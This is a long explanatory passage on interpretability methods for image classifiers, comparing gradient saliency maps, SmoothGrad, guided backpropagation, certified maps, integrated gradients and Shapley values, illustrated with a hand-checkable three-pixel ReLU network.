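# Explaining image classifier predictions: saliency and attribution maps compared with neuron ablation

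## Explaining one prediction of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks a label for it from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "ski resort". Current classifiers are almost all neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come out of training on many example pictures. Anyone who has the file can inspect every one of those numbers, and still nobody can read off from millions of weights why one photograph came out as "truck". Researchers have two main kinds of tool for the job. A saliency map, or heat map, scores the pixels of the picture by how much they mattered to the result and shows the scores as an image. Neuron ablation works inside the network: the researcher switches off one part and measures what happens to the output. (Vision scientists also use "saliency map" for a map of where people's eyes go,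 which is a different subject.)

### From pixels to a score

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. In the usual 8-bit format, a grey pixel has a value from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour picture has three such grids, one each for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels therefore contains 150,528 numbers.

Convolutional networks were the standard way to turn such grids into labels from about 2012 to 2020, according to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025). These networks use filters, which are small blocks of weights. In the lecture's example, the picture measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, and the filter measures 5 by 5 by 3. The network places the filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the number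 underneath, and adds up the products and a constant. The resulting number is large where that part of the picture resembles the pattern in the filter. The network then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. A filter 5 pixels wide fits into 28 positions across a picture 32 pixels wide, so the full sweep produces a 28 by 28 grid, called the filter's feature map. Six filters produce a stack of six feature maps, which the next layer takes as its input, using filters that measure 5 by 5 by 6. After training, filters in the first layer often respond to oriented edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

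Between layers, the network applies a nonlinear function, most commonly the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear step, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Pooling layers shrink the feature maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block. At the end, fully connected layers combine the remaining values into one raw score per class, called the logit.

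The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second logit falls from 1 to −1 and the others stay the same, the first class's probability rises to 0.84, although its own logit has not changed. This is a good reason to explain the logit rather than the probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of such explanations, also explains the logit.

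### What counts as a neuron

In a convolutional network, "neuron", "unit" and "channel" usually mean one filter together with the whole feature map it produces. Bau, Zhu and colleagues use "unit" this way in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). Each unit has an activation at every position of the image, and removing it means setting its output to zero. The last convolutional layer of the network they studied has 512 units.

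Since 2021 much of the field has switched to the vision transformer, which has different parts from earlier image classifiers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced it. The model cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 picture gives 196 patches. The network multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, the patch's token, and adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. One extra token, the class token, belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole picture.

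The tokens then pass through a series of layers, each with two stages. In the attention stage, each token receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights that the network computes anew for each picture. Each such averaging is called an attention head, and several heads run in parallel. In the other stage, a small two-layer network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. After the last layer, the network computes the logits from the class token. Because attention combines information from across the whole picture from the first layer on, a token in a later layer may hold much information from patches other than its own, which makes it harder to trace a score back to a place in the picture.

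The base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP of 3,072 hidden units, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 hidden units. Researchers tend to call these hidden units the transformer's neurons, as in *ReMem* (2025), a paper on compressing vision transformers into smaller models. Each unit has one activation per token, so its values over the patches form a coarse grid, much like a feature map.

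Neurons are convenient units because the network's builders defined them, but it is less clear whether they are the right units for understanding the network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes them as the most direct internal units of a model and adds that a single neuron frequently responds to several unrelated things.

### The gradient

The course notes for Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* stress that a network is a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. Each logit therefore has a derivative with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. The list of these derivatives, one per pixel, is the gradient.

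The chain rule gives the gradient by multiplying the slopes along each path from the pixel to the logit and adding up the results. ReLU has a slope of 1 where its input is positive and 0 where it is negative. At exactly zero its slope is undefined, and software picks a value by convention. For example, if the score is 2 × ReLU(3x − 4), then at x = 2 the ReLU is active and the derivative is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6, so raising x by 0.1 raises the score by 0.6. At x = 1 the ReLU's input is −1 and the derivative is zero, even though raising x to 2 would raise the score from 0 to 4, because a derivative only describes the effect of very small changes to the picture.

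Gradient saliency maps are appealing because they are fast to compute. A single backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, gives the derivative for every pixel at once. Changing the pixels one at a time and rerunning the network would take at least one run per pixel.

### Three questions about one score

"Why did this picture get this score?" can mean at least three things, and a lot of confusion comes from treating them as one.

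Explaining one prediction of an image classifier can mean finding which pixels the score is most sensitive to, or how much each pixel contributed to the score. Suppose a classifier has only two inputs, a and b, and its score is 3a + b. The score is three times as sensitive to a as to b. But when a = 1 and b = 10, the score is 13, and b contributed 10 of those points while a contributed only 3, measured from an input of zeros. In his textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, Christoph Molnar makes a similar distinction between methods. Some show whether changing a pixel would change the prediction, while others compare the image with a reference image and divide the difference in score among the pixels.

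Nothing about a and b shows which internal parts of the network carry out the computation. One network might compute 3a + b with two neurons and another with forty, some of which cancel others, and the two would give identical scores for every input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly object that heat maps can highlight the influential regions of an image without revealing how the model represents those pixels and uses them from layer to layer. Bau and colleagues describe saliency methods as showing where a network looks, and the analysis of units as showing what it looks for.

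The choice of what to examine doesn't determine the method, though. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that work on input features and internal components relies on the same three techniques: changing something and measuring the effect, taking gradients, and fitting a simple linear model to the network's responses. A researcher can black out a patch of pixels or switch off a neuron, or take the derivative of the logit with respect to either. Zhang and colleagues still expect the results to differ at times. In their hypothetical example, the input scores give no sign that a model relies on sensitive features, but studying its components reveals neurons that encode a biased pattern.

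### One picture or many

Explaining one prediction is a different task from describing a model. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of explanation according to who is asking. A local explanation gives a doctor the reasons for the diagnosis on one patient's X-ray. A semi-local explanation gives bird experts in a nature reserve the features that a model uses for a whole species. A global explanation gives all the model's decision rules, which people may want when a task demands high reliability.

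A heat map is local, meaning it covers only one picture, and looking at many of them is a poor way to learn what a model does in general. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, consider it infeasible to find recurring patterns by reviewing heat maps one by one, but they also think that global summaries oversimplify. As a compromise, they name the parts of each picture, such as the eyes of a Chihuahua, and tabulate how much influence the heat maps give to each part across many pictures.

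Ablation can help explain a single prediction or describe a model's behaviour across a dataset. Switching off a neuron while the network processes one photograph shows how the neuron affects the logit for that photograph. Bau and colleagues instead measured the change in each class's accuracy over many photographs, which describes the model on that collection. A neuron that detects snow might be indispensable for recognising ski resorts in general but have no effect on the prediction for a ski resort photographed in July, because its activation is already zero. Setting a heat map of one photograph beside a table of accuracy losses therefore does not, by itself, compare two explanations of the same thing.

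### Attribution, baseline, ablation, faithfulness

An attribution is a number assigned to each part of the input, or to each neuron, to represent its share in or influence on one output. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) write the attributions for an input with n variables as a vector of n numbers, where the i-th number reflects the influence of the i-th variable on the network's output. A heat map shows the numbers for the pixels as an image.

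A share can only be measured against a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information. Sarpong and Commey list the usual baselines as all zeros, the average of the data, examples drawn from the training data, or a specially made reference such as a blurred copy of the picture. None of these removes the input entirely, since the network scores even an all-black image like any other. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and want authors to report those assumptions along with the heat map.

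Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with a fixed value and measuring the effect on the output. Choosing that value raises the same difficulty as choosing a replacement for input pixels. Zero is the obvious choice, and for a neuron that ends in a ReLU, it is the activation when the neuron's pattern is absent. But if a neuron is active on nearly every picture, the later layers have rarely received a zero from it, and its average activation may better represent the absence of particular information.

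An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually uses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which deals with text rather than images, states that an explanation can be coherent and persuasive and still miss the computations that produced the output. In an example from Molnar, a well-known convolutional network correctly classified a photograph of ramen as "soup bowl" with a probability of 50%. One heat map marked the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks. A second, from another method, marked the egg and the upper part of the bowl. Both are plausible explanations, and Molnar concludes that we do not know which is right.

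Nobody knows the true attributions for a real network, so researchers have to test attribution maps indirectly. Deng and colleagues regard this missing ground truth as one of the main reasons disputes about faithfulness persist. They ran nine popular methods on one photograph of a bird and got visibly different maps. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), most of the indirect tests for attributions alter the inputs that the explanation marks as important and measure how the output changes.

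### A network small enough to check by hand

When two heat maps of a real network disagree, it is hard to tell whether one of them is wrong or whether they answer different questions. A toy network removes some of that doubt, because every step of it is in plain view. This one has three pixels, x1, x2 and x3, with brightness from 0 to 1, three hidden neurons and one logit, F:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
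- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3)
- F = h1 − h2 + 0.5 × h3

The picture to explain is (1, 1, 1), with all three pixels fully bright. Its hidden values are 2, 1 and 1, so F = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The baseline is the all-black picture (0, 0, 0). Its input to h2 is −1, which ReLU turns into zero. The other two neurons are also zero, so F = 0. Any method that divides the score therefore distributes a total of 1.5 points. Each neuron has a single activation instead of a feature map, so the example does not suit methods that need a spatial grid.

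| Picture (x1, x2, x3) | h1 | h2 | h3 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0), the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1), the picture to explain | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The pixels x1 and x2 are redundant. Either one alone, at full brightness, raises the score to 1, and the other then adds nothing. They could be compared to two glimpses of the same wheel in a picture of a truck, where either is enough to identify the truck. The pixel x3 contributes separately through h3, at half weight.

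The neuron h2 produces the redundancy. Its weight in the logit is negative, so it lowers the score whenever it is active. But it only becomes active once x1 and x2 together exceed 1, when the picture holds more evidence for the class than the network needs, and it then cancels every further increase in h1. One could describe h2 equally well as evidence against the class, because its weight is negative, or as the part that makes the network give two glimpses of a wheel the same score as one.

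## Gradient maps

The simplest heat map is the gradient itself, drawn as an image. When the three-pixel network is given the picture (1, 1, 1), all three neurons are active, so every ReLU has a slope of 1. Brightening x1 slightly raises h1 and h2 by the same amount, but h2 is subtracted in the logit, so the two effects cancel. The same is true of x2. Only x3 affects the logit, with a slope of 0.5, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0.5). A map of these numbers shows only x3, although x1 and x2 together contribute 1 of the logit's 1.5.

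### What the derivative measures

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient of the class probability to explain a single decision of any classifier. With two classes, the sign of each entry shows whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size indicates how strongly. They tested this on measurements of 150 iris flowers, using a nearest-neighbour classifier to distinguish Iris versicolor from two other species. That classifier has no derivative, so they fitted a smooth approximation to it and differentiated that. The gradients for the two other species pointed in opposite directions because Iris setosa has smaller petals than versicolor and Iris virginica has larger ones. A ranking of features for the whole dataset would have shown that petal size matters, but not this difference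 in direction.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to convolutional networks and gave the derivation that most later work repeats. If the score of a picture I were linear, S(I) = w · I + b, the size of each weight in w would show the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular picture I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it:

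S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w is the gradient of S at I₀.

The gradient map therefore shows the weights of a linear model that matches the network in the immediate neighbourhood of one picture.

For the toy network at (1, 1, 1), the approximation is F ≈ 1.5 + 0.5 × (x3 − 1). In a ReLU network, the approximation stays exact until some neuron switches on or off. Here, it is exact as long as x1 + x2 is at least 1. Blacking out x1 leaves the score at 1.5, as the approximation predicts. Blacking out x2 as well lowers the true score to 0.5, but the approximation still gives 1.5. A pixel that contributed a great deal can therefore have a gradient of zero because of saturation, where a small change to an input that matters no longer moves the output.

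Differentiating the probability instead of the logit adds a second source of saturation. Once a class has a probability close to 1, the softmax is almost flat, and the derivative shrinks towards zero for every pixel. Baehrens and colleagues note that their explanation is all zeros wherever the probability is constant. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit, which avoids this problem but not the saturation inside the network.

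Even so, gradients of real networks carry much information about where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. They took typical object colours from the parts of each photograph where the map was brightest (the top 5%) and background colours from where it was darkest (the bottom 30%). A segmentation program then used these colours to outline the object. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. This is respectable for a network trained only on class labels, without marked locations, though it is partly due to the segmentation program.

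### From derivatives to a picture

A colour photograph has three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, but a heat map shows only one number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value, so −0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.8.

Taking the absolute value hides whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) write in *SmoothGrad* that the usefulness of the sign depends on the images. Handwritten digits in the usual test set are always white on black, so a positive derivative marks a place where more white would support the class. In photographs, a white ball on a dark background would have positive derivatives and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, although both are equally good evidence for "ball". Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps of photographs by using absolute values. But these maps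 can't distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, or sensitivity to brightness from sensitivity to hue, since derivatives of (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 0, −0.8) both become 0.8.

Maps of the same derivatives can easily look different depending on the colour scale. A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest, and a scale that accommodates them can leave the rest of the map almost black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile to avoid this.

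### Gradient times input

Multiplying each derivative by its pixel's value is meant to measure how much the pixel contributes to the score, rather than how sensitive the score is to that pixel. In the earlier example, where the score is 3a + b, the products are 3 for a and 10 for b, which match their contributions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a work on explaining large vision models, traces the method to Shrikumar and colleagues, who wanted sharper maps.

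In the toy network the product is (0, 0, 0.5), the same as the gradient, because every pixel has the value 1. Its entries add up to 0.5, but the score is 1.5. With all three neurons active, the formula for F simplifies to 1 + 0.5 × x3. The difference is the constant 1, which comes from the −1 inside h2 and belongs to no pixel. Sarpong and Commey write that gradient times input satisfies completeness only when the model is linear, but a ReLU network without added constants also satisfies it, because doubling every pixel then doubles the score. Most networks have such constants. Sarpong and Commey also describe the method as the one-step version of integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of pictures between the baseline and the real one.

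Multiplying the gradient by the input gives any pixel with the value 0 an attribution of 0, whatever its derivative. If 0 stands for black, the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Many networks receive pictures with the average subtracted, and then pixels of average colour get an attribution of 0 instead. Smilkov and colleagues add that some of the map's sharpness may come from the photograph, since a black-and-white edge in the picture produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

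### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two other methods alter the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, designed deconvolution to show what pattern in an image activated a given neuron. They keep one activation in a layer, set the rest to zero and send the signal backwards by repeating three steps. The first undoes the pooling by returning each value to the position of the maximum, recorded during the forward pass. The second applies a ReLU to the backward signal, and the third applies the layer's filters in flipped form. The resulting projections showed that one feature map in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background, although the image patches that activated it most seemed to have little in common.

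Simonyan and colleagues compared this procedure with the gradient step by step and found that they differ only at the ReLU. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two rules and named the result guided backpropagation. In the table, z is the ReLU's input in the forward pass, and R is the signal arriving from the layer above in the backward pass. If the condition isn't met, the ReLU passes back zero.

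| Method | The ReLU passes R back if | Map for (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| Deconvolution | R > 0 | (1, 1, 0.5) |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | (1, 1, 0.5) |

The last column can be checked by sending a signal of 1 back from the logit. It reaches h1 as 1, h2 as −1 and h3 as 0.5. The gradient rule passes all three back, and the 1 and the −1 cancel at x1 and x2. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both discard the −1, so the 1 is not cancelled.

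Deconvolution gives (1, 1, 0.5) for the all-black picture too, because its ReLU rule does not use the forward pass. In a network with pooling, the result still depends on the picture through the recorded positions of the maxima. Springenberg and colleagues used a network without pooling, where deconvolution produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers. Guided backpropagation makes the result depend on the picture through the condition on z, and it gave them much cleaner images.

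On the toy picture, guided backpropagation seems to do better than the gradient only because it leaves out h2, which makes x1 and x2 visible again. It would still leave out h2 if the neuron's weight in the logit were −3 instead of −1. Brightening x1 would then lower the score, with a derivative of −2, but guided backpropagation would still give x1 a value of 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, count this inability to show negative influence as a clear drawback of both methods. Springenberg and colleagues point out that neither computes a true gradient.

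RectGrad, another variant of the rule that Wang and colleagues review, passes R back only if R times the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. In the toy network these products are 2, −1 and 0.5, so a threshold of 1 would remove x3 and leave (1, 1, 0), nearly the reverse of the gradient map.

Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation made the sharpest maps of the methods they compared but often failed on objects in front of a uniform background. In pictures with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, its maps for the two classes also differed the least. A map that barely changes with the class explains poorly why the network chose one class over the other.

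### Noise and SmoothGrad

A raw gradient map of a photograph usually shows scattered bright dots, somewhat denser around the object. Smilkov and colleagues thought this might be because the scattered pixels really are central to the decision, or because the derivatives fluctuate so quickly from one picture to the next that their values at any single picture mean little.

The toy network shows how a derivative can jump. For the picture (0.5, 0.49, 1), the first two pixels add up to 0.99, h2 is inactive, the score is 1.49 and the gradient is (1, 1, 0.5). Brightening x2 by 0.02, about five steps on the 8-bit scale, raises the sum above 1 and switches h2 on. The score becomes 1.5 and the gradient drops to (0, 0, 0.5). The score has risen by only 0.01, but the first two pixels have gone from the most important in the map to the least important. A real network has thousands of such switching points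 near any photograph. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives with respect to one pixel in a photograph of a gazelle while they added noise too faint for a person to see. The derivatives changed substantially, even though the network classified every version correctly.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps M of many noisy copies of the picture x:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

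Each ε is a fresh set of random numbers, one per pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values, and saw little change beyond n = 50. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with σ at 5% to 20% and about 50 copies.

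With σ = 0.15 and many noisy copies, SmoothGrad gives about (0.52, 0.52, 0.5) for the first of the two toy pictures and (0.48, 0.48, 0.5) for the second, so the jump between them almost disappears. However, it does not change the gradient map for the saturated picture (1, 1, 1), which remains (0, 0, 0.5) because h2 stays active in nearly every noisy copy.

There is little evidence that smoothed maps explain predictions better, rather than just looking better. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images. Sarpong and Commey explain that SmoothGrad is the gradient of a different function, the average score over noisy copies of the image.

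Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tried to measure what is lost in that substitution. They first looked for the source of the noise by training otherwise identical networks in which a smooth curve, (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βz)), replaced the ReLU. A larger β makes the curve bend more sharply. On all four of their dataset versions, sharper bends produced grainier maps. This is good evidence that the grain comes from the network and not from how the map is drawn, but it doesn't show that the scattered pixels contributed much to the score.

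They then compared the graininess of each method's maps with that of the plain gradient and treated the difference as a loss of faithfulness. SmoothGrad reduced graininess by about a quarter on a small ReLU network, by 6% on ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, and by less than 1% on a vision transformer. An obvious weakness of this measure is that two maps can be equally grainy but highlight different pixels. It also makes the plain gradient perfectly faithful by definition, a standard that anyone interested in the effects of larger changes to a picture has no reason to accept.

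### Small changes to the picture

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, deliberately searched for nearly identical pictures with very different gradient maps. They started from 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes. Their program changes each pixel value by a small amount, at most 8, and searches step by step for the change that alters the map most while the predicted label stays the same. The search uses the derivative of the gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so they ran it on a copy of the network with the ReLUs replaced by a smooth function. The resulting pictures also changed the original network's maps. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it.

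Random changes also altered the maps. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. This held for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method. But the overall shape of the maps did not change much, so random noise mostly changes how nearby pixels rank against each other, and moving the map to another object takes a deliberate search.

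Others found the same effect. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) shows a photograph of a bull mastiff that a network recognised with a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it, although the two gradient maps were very different. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues could make the new map show whatever they chose. The map for one of their manipulated pictures reads "this explanation was manipulated".

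Tiny changes to a picture can add up to a large change in its gradient map, partly because there are so many pixels to change. To a first approximation, a small change δ to the picture changes the gradient by H · δ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A photograph has well over a hundred thousand values, and the effects of changing many of them slightly add up if each change has the right sign. In a very simple model, the change that most alters the map also alters the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues show that this doesn't hold in deeper networks, so an attacker can change the map without changing the label.

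They don't conclude that gradient maps are wrong, since each map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at its own image, and the two maps differ because those sensitivities differ. This defence is sound but limited. In their own example, a doctor uses the map of a tissue image to decide where to take a biopsy. If the map of a second, indistinguishable image highlights a different spot, the accuracy of both maps does little to help the doctor choose between them.

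One response is to train networks whose gradients vary less. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) studied adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to fool it. For a one-layer model, they prove that the change in the map is at most the activation function's maximum curvature times the squared length of the weight vector times the size of the change to the picture. A ReLU's curvature is infinite where it bends, so the bound gives no guarantee for ReLUs. In their experiments, adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them steadier under noise. It also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 90.9% to 80.5%, and made the maps change more relative to changes in the logits. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during training partly reversed this last effect. Retraining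 produces a new network, whose maps can't explain the old network's predictions.

### Certified maps

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee that works with an existing network and any attribution method. They make 100 copies of the picture, add noise with σ = 0.15 to each, and compute a heat map for each copy, setting the top K% of pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. If a pixel gets the same value in clearly more than 75% of the copies, they certify it as important (1) or unimportant (0). Otherwise they abstain. A theorem guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that no change to the picture with a length below 0.10 can alter a certified pixel's value, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

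A radius of 0.10 is small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it allows a single value to change by 0.10, or every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture to change by about a fifteenth of an 8-bit step. Shifting every value by 8 steps, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, would require a radius of about 12. Anani and colleagues also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, at which most methods had fewer certified pixels.

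The guarantee applies to the averaged, two-valued map, not the original heat map, and covers only stability. Suppose the procedure marks as important only the pixel that the plain gradient ranks highest in the toy picture (1, 1, 1). That pixel is x3 in nearly every noisy copy, so the procedure certifies x1 and x2 as unimportant, although blacking out both would lower the picture's score by two thirds.

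Anani and colleagues certified 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers (four convolutional networks and one vision transformer), using 100 photographs. In pixel-level maps, the plain gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both did well, and RISE did best. RISE covers the picture with thousands of random masks and records the scores. LRP passes the score back through the network by fixed rules that preserve the total.

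All methods did better when Anani and colleagues computed the maps at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged them. At that layer, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest rates on the convolutional networks, but only because their maps were almost the same grid pattern for every picture. To detect such maps, the researchers joined four photographs of different classes into one picture and checked whether the certified pixels for a class fell in the right quarter. The grid patterns did no better than chance. RISE and LRP put nearly all their certified pixels in the right quarter when K was 10%, and deleting their certified pixels from ordinary photographs made the class probability fall steeply. RISE also did well on the vision transformer, where the researchers did not test LRP because it has no direct extension to that architecture.

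## Dividing the score among the pixels

The gradient map of the toy picture (1, 1, 1) leaves out x1 and x2. Another family of methods divides the picture's total score of 1.5 points among all three pixels.

The shares have to add up to the total, which is the property called completeness:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Here x is the picture, x′ is the baseline and aᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. Depending on the method, researchers also call this property conservation or summation-to-delta. It is a weak requirement because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it is a single equation with as many unknowns as there are pixels. For the toy picture, the attributions (1.5, 0, 0) and (−10, 10, 1.5) both satisfy it. Every method therefore needs a further rule for dividing the points, and different rules can give different maps.

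### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, follow the score all the way from the baseline to the picture, instead of taking the slope only at the picture. Their method, integrated gradients, fades the picture in through the intermediate pictures x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives a copy of the photograph at 30% of its brightness. The attribution of pixel i is

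IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In words, it is the pixel's change in value times its average derivative along the way.

For the toy picture, the intermediate pictures are (α, α, α). When α is below 0.5, x1 and x2 add up to less than 1, so h2 is inactive and the gradient is (1, 1, 0.5). Above 0.5, h2 is active and the gradient is (0, 0, 0.5). The average gradient is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Because each pixel changes by 1, these values are also the attributions, and they add up to 1.5.

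Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score at stage α. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. A ReLU has no derivative at its bend, but the score is continuous there, and a typical path crosses only a finite number of bends, which add nothing to the integral.

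In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced pictures:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

With m = 5, h2 is inactive at two of the five toy pictures, so the result is (0.4, 0.4, 0.5), which sums to only 1.3. With m = 51 the sum is 1.48. Completeness is therefore a useful check on the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the sum with the difference in score and take more steps if the two don't match. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error below 5%. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, use 200 steps and a black baseline, which they describe as standard practice.

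### The Shapley value

Instead of fading in all the pixels together, one could get from the baseline to the picture by switching on x1 fully, then x2, then x3. The score would go from 0 to 1, stay at 1, and end at 1.5, so the attributions would be (1, 0, 0.5). Switching on x2 first would give (0, 1, 0.5). Both results are complete, but they give all the credit for the redundant pair to whichever pixel came first. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable pixels.

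Averaging over all possible orders also removes the favouritism. The result is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's earnings among its members:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ]

S runs over every set of pixels that does not include pixel i, and F(S) is the score when the pixels in S have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the proportion of all n! orders in which exactly the pixels in S come before i. Adding x1 to S raises the score by 1 if S does not contain x2 and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The two sets without x2 are the empty set, with a weight of 1/3, and {x3}, with a weight of 1/6, so φ₁ = 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5. By symmetry x2 also gets 0.5, and x3 gets 0.5 because it adds that amount in every order. The Shapley values are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the same as the integrated gradients.

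Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide the same score differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and input values of (1, 3). The first input is the smaller one all along the straight path, so integrated gradients gives it the whole point. The Shapley value gives each input half a point, because neither raises the score without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. That seems right, since the first input limits the score at every stage, but raising the score requires both inputs.

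Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularized the Shapley value under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They prove that it is the only way to divide the score that meets three conditions. The attributions must be complete, a missing feature must get zero, and the attributions must be consistent. Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much to the score in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, its attribution must be at least as high in the first model as in the second.

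The theorem doesn't specify how to fill in a missing pixel. Ideally, Lundberg and Lee would average the model's output over all the values the missing pixels might have had, given the visible ones. Since this is hard to compute, they suggest filling in the missing pixels from other examples as if the pixels were independent, or using average values. Each choice gives different Shapley values, and the theorem guarantees that they are unique only for that choice.

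The other difficulty is the cost. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels and therefore 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible sets. The usual way out is to score superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels, and even then to try only a sample of the sets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP hides random sets of superpixels, records the scores and fits a linear model to them. If a set leaves s of the M superpixels visible, it gets a weight of

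(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. They prove that with these weights and all possible sets, the coefficients of the linear model are exactly the Shapley values. With a sample of sets, they are estimates.

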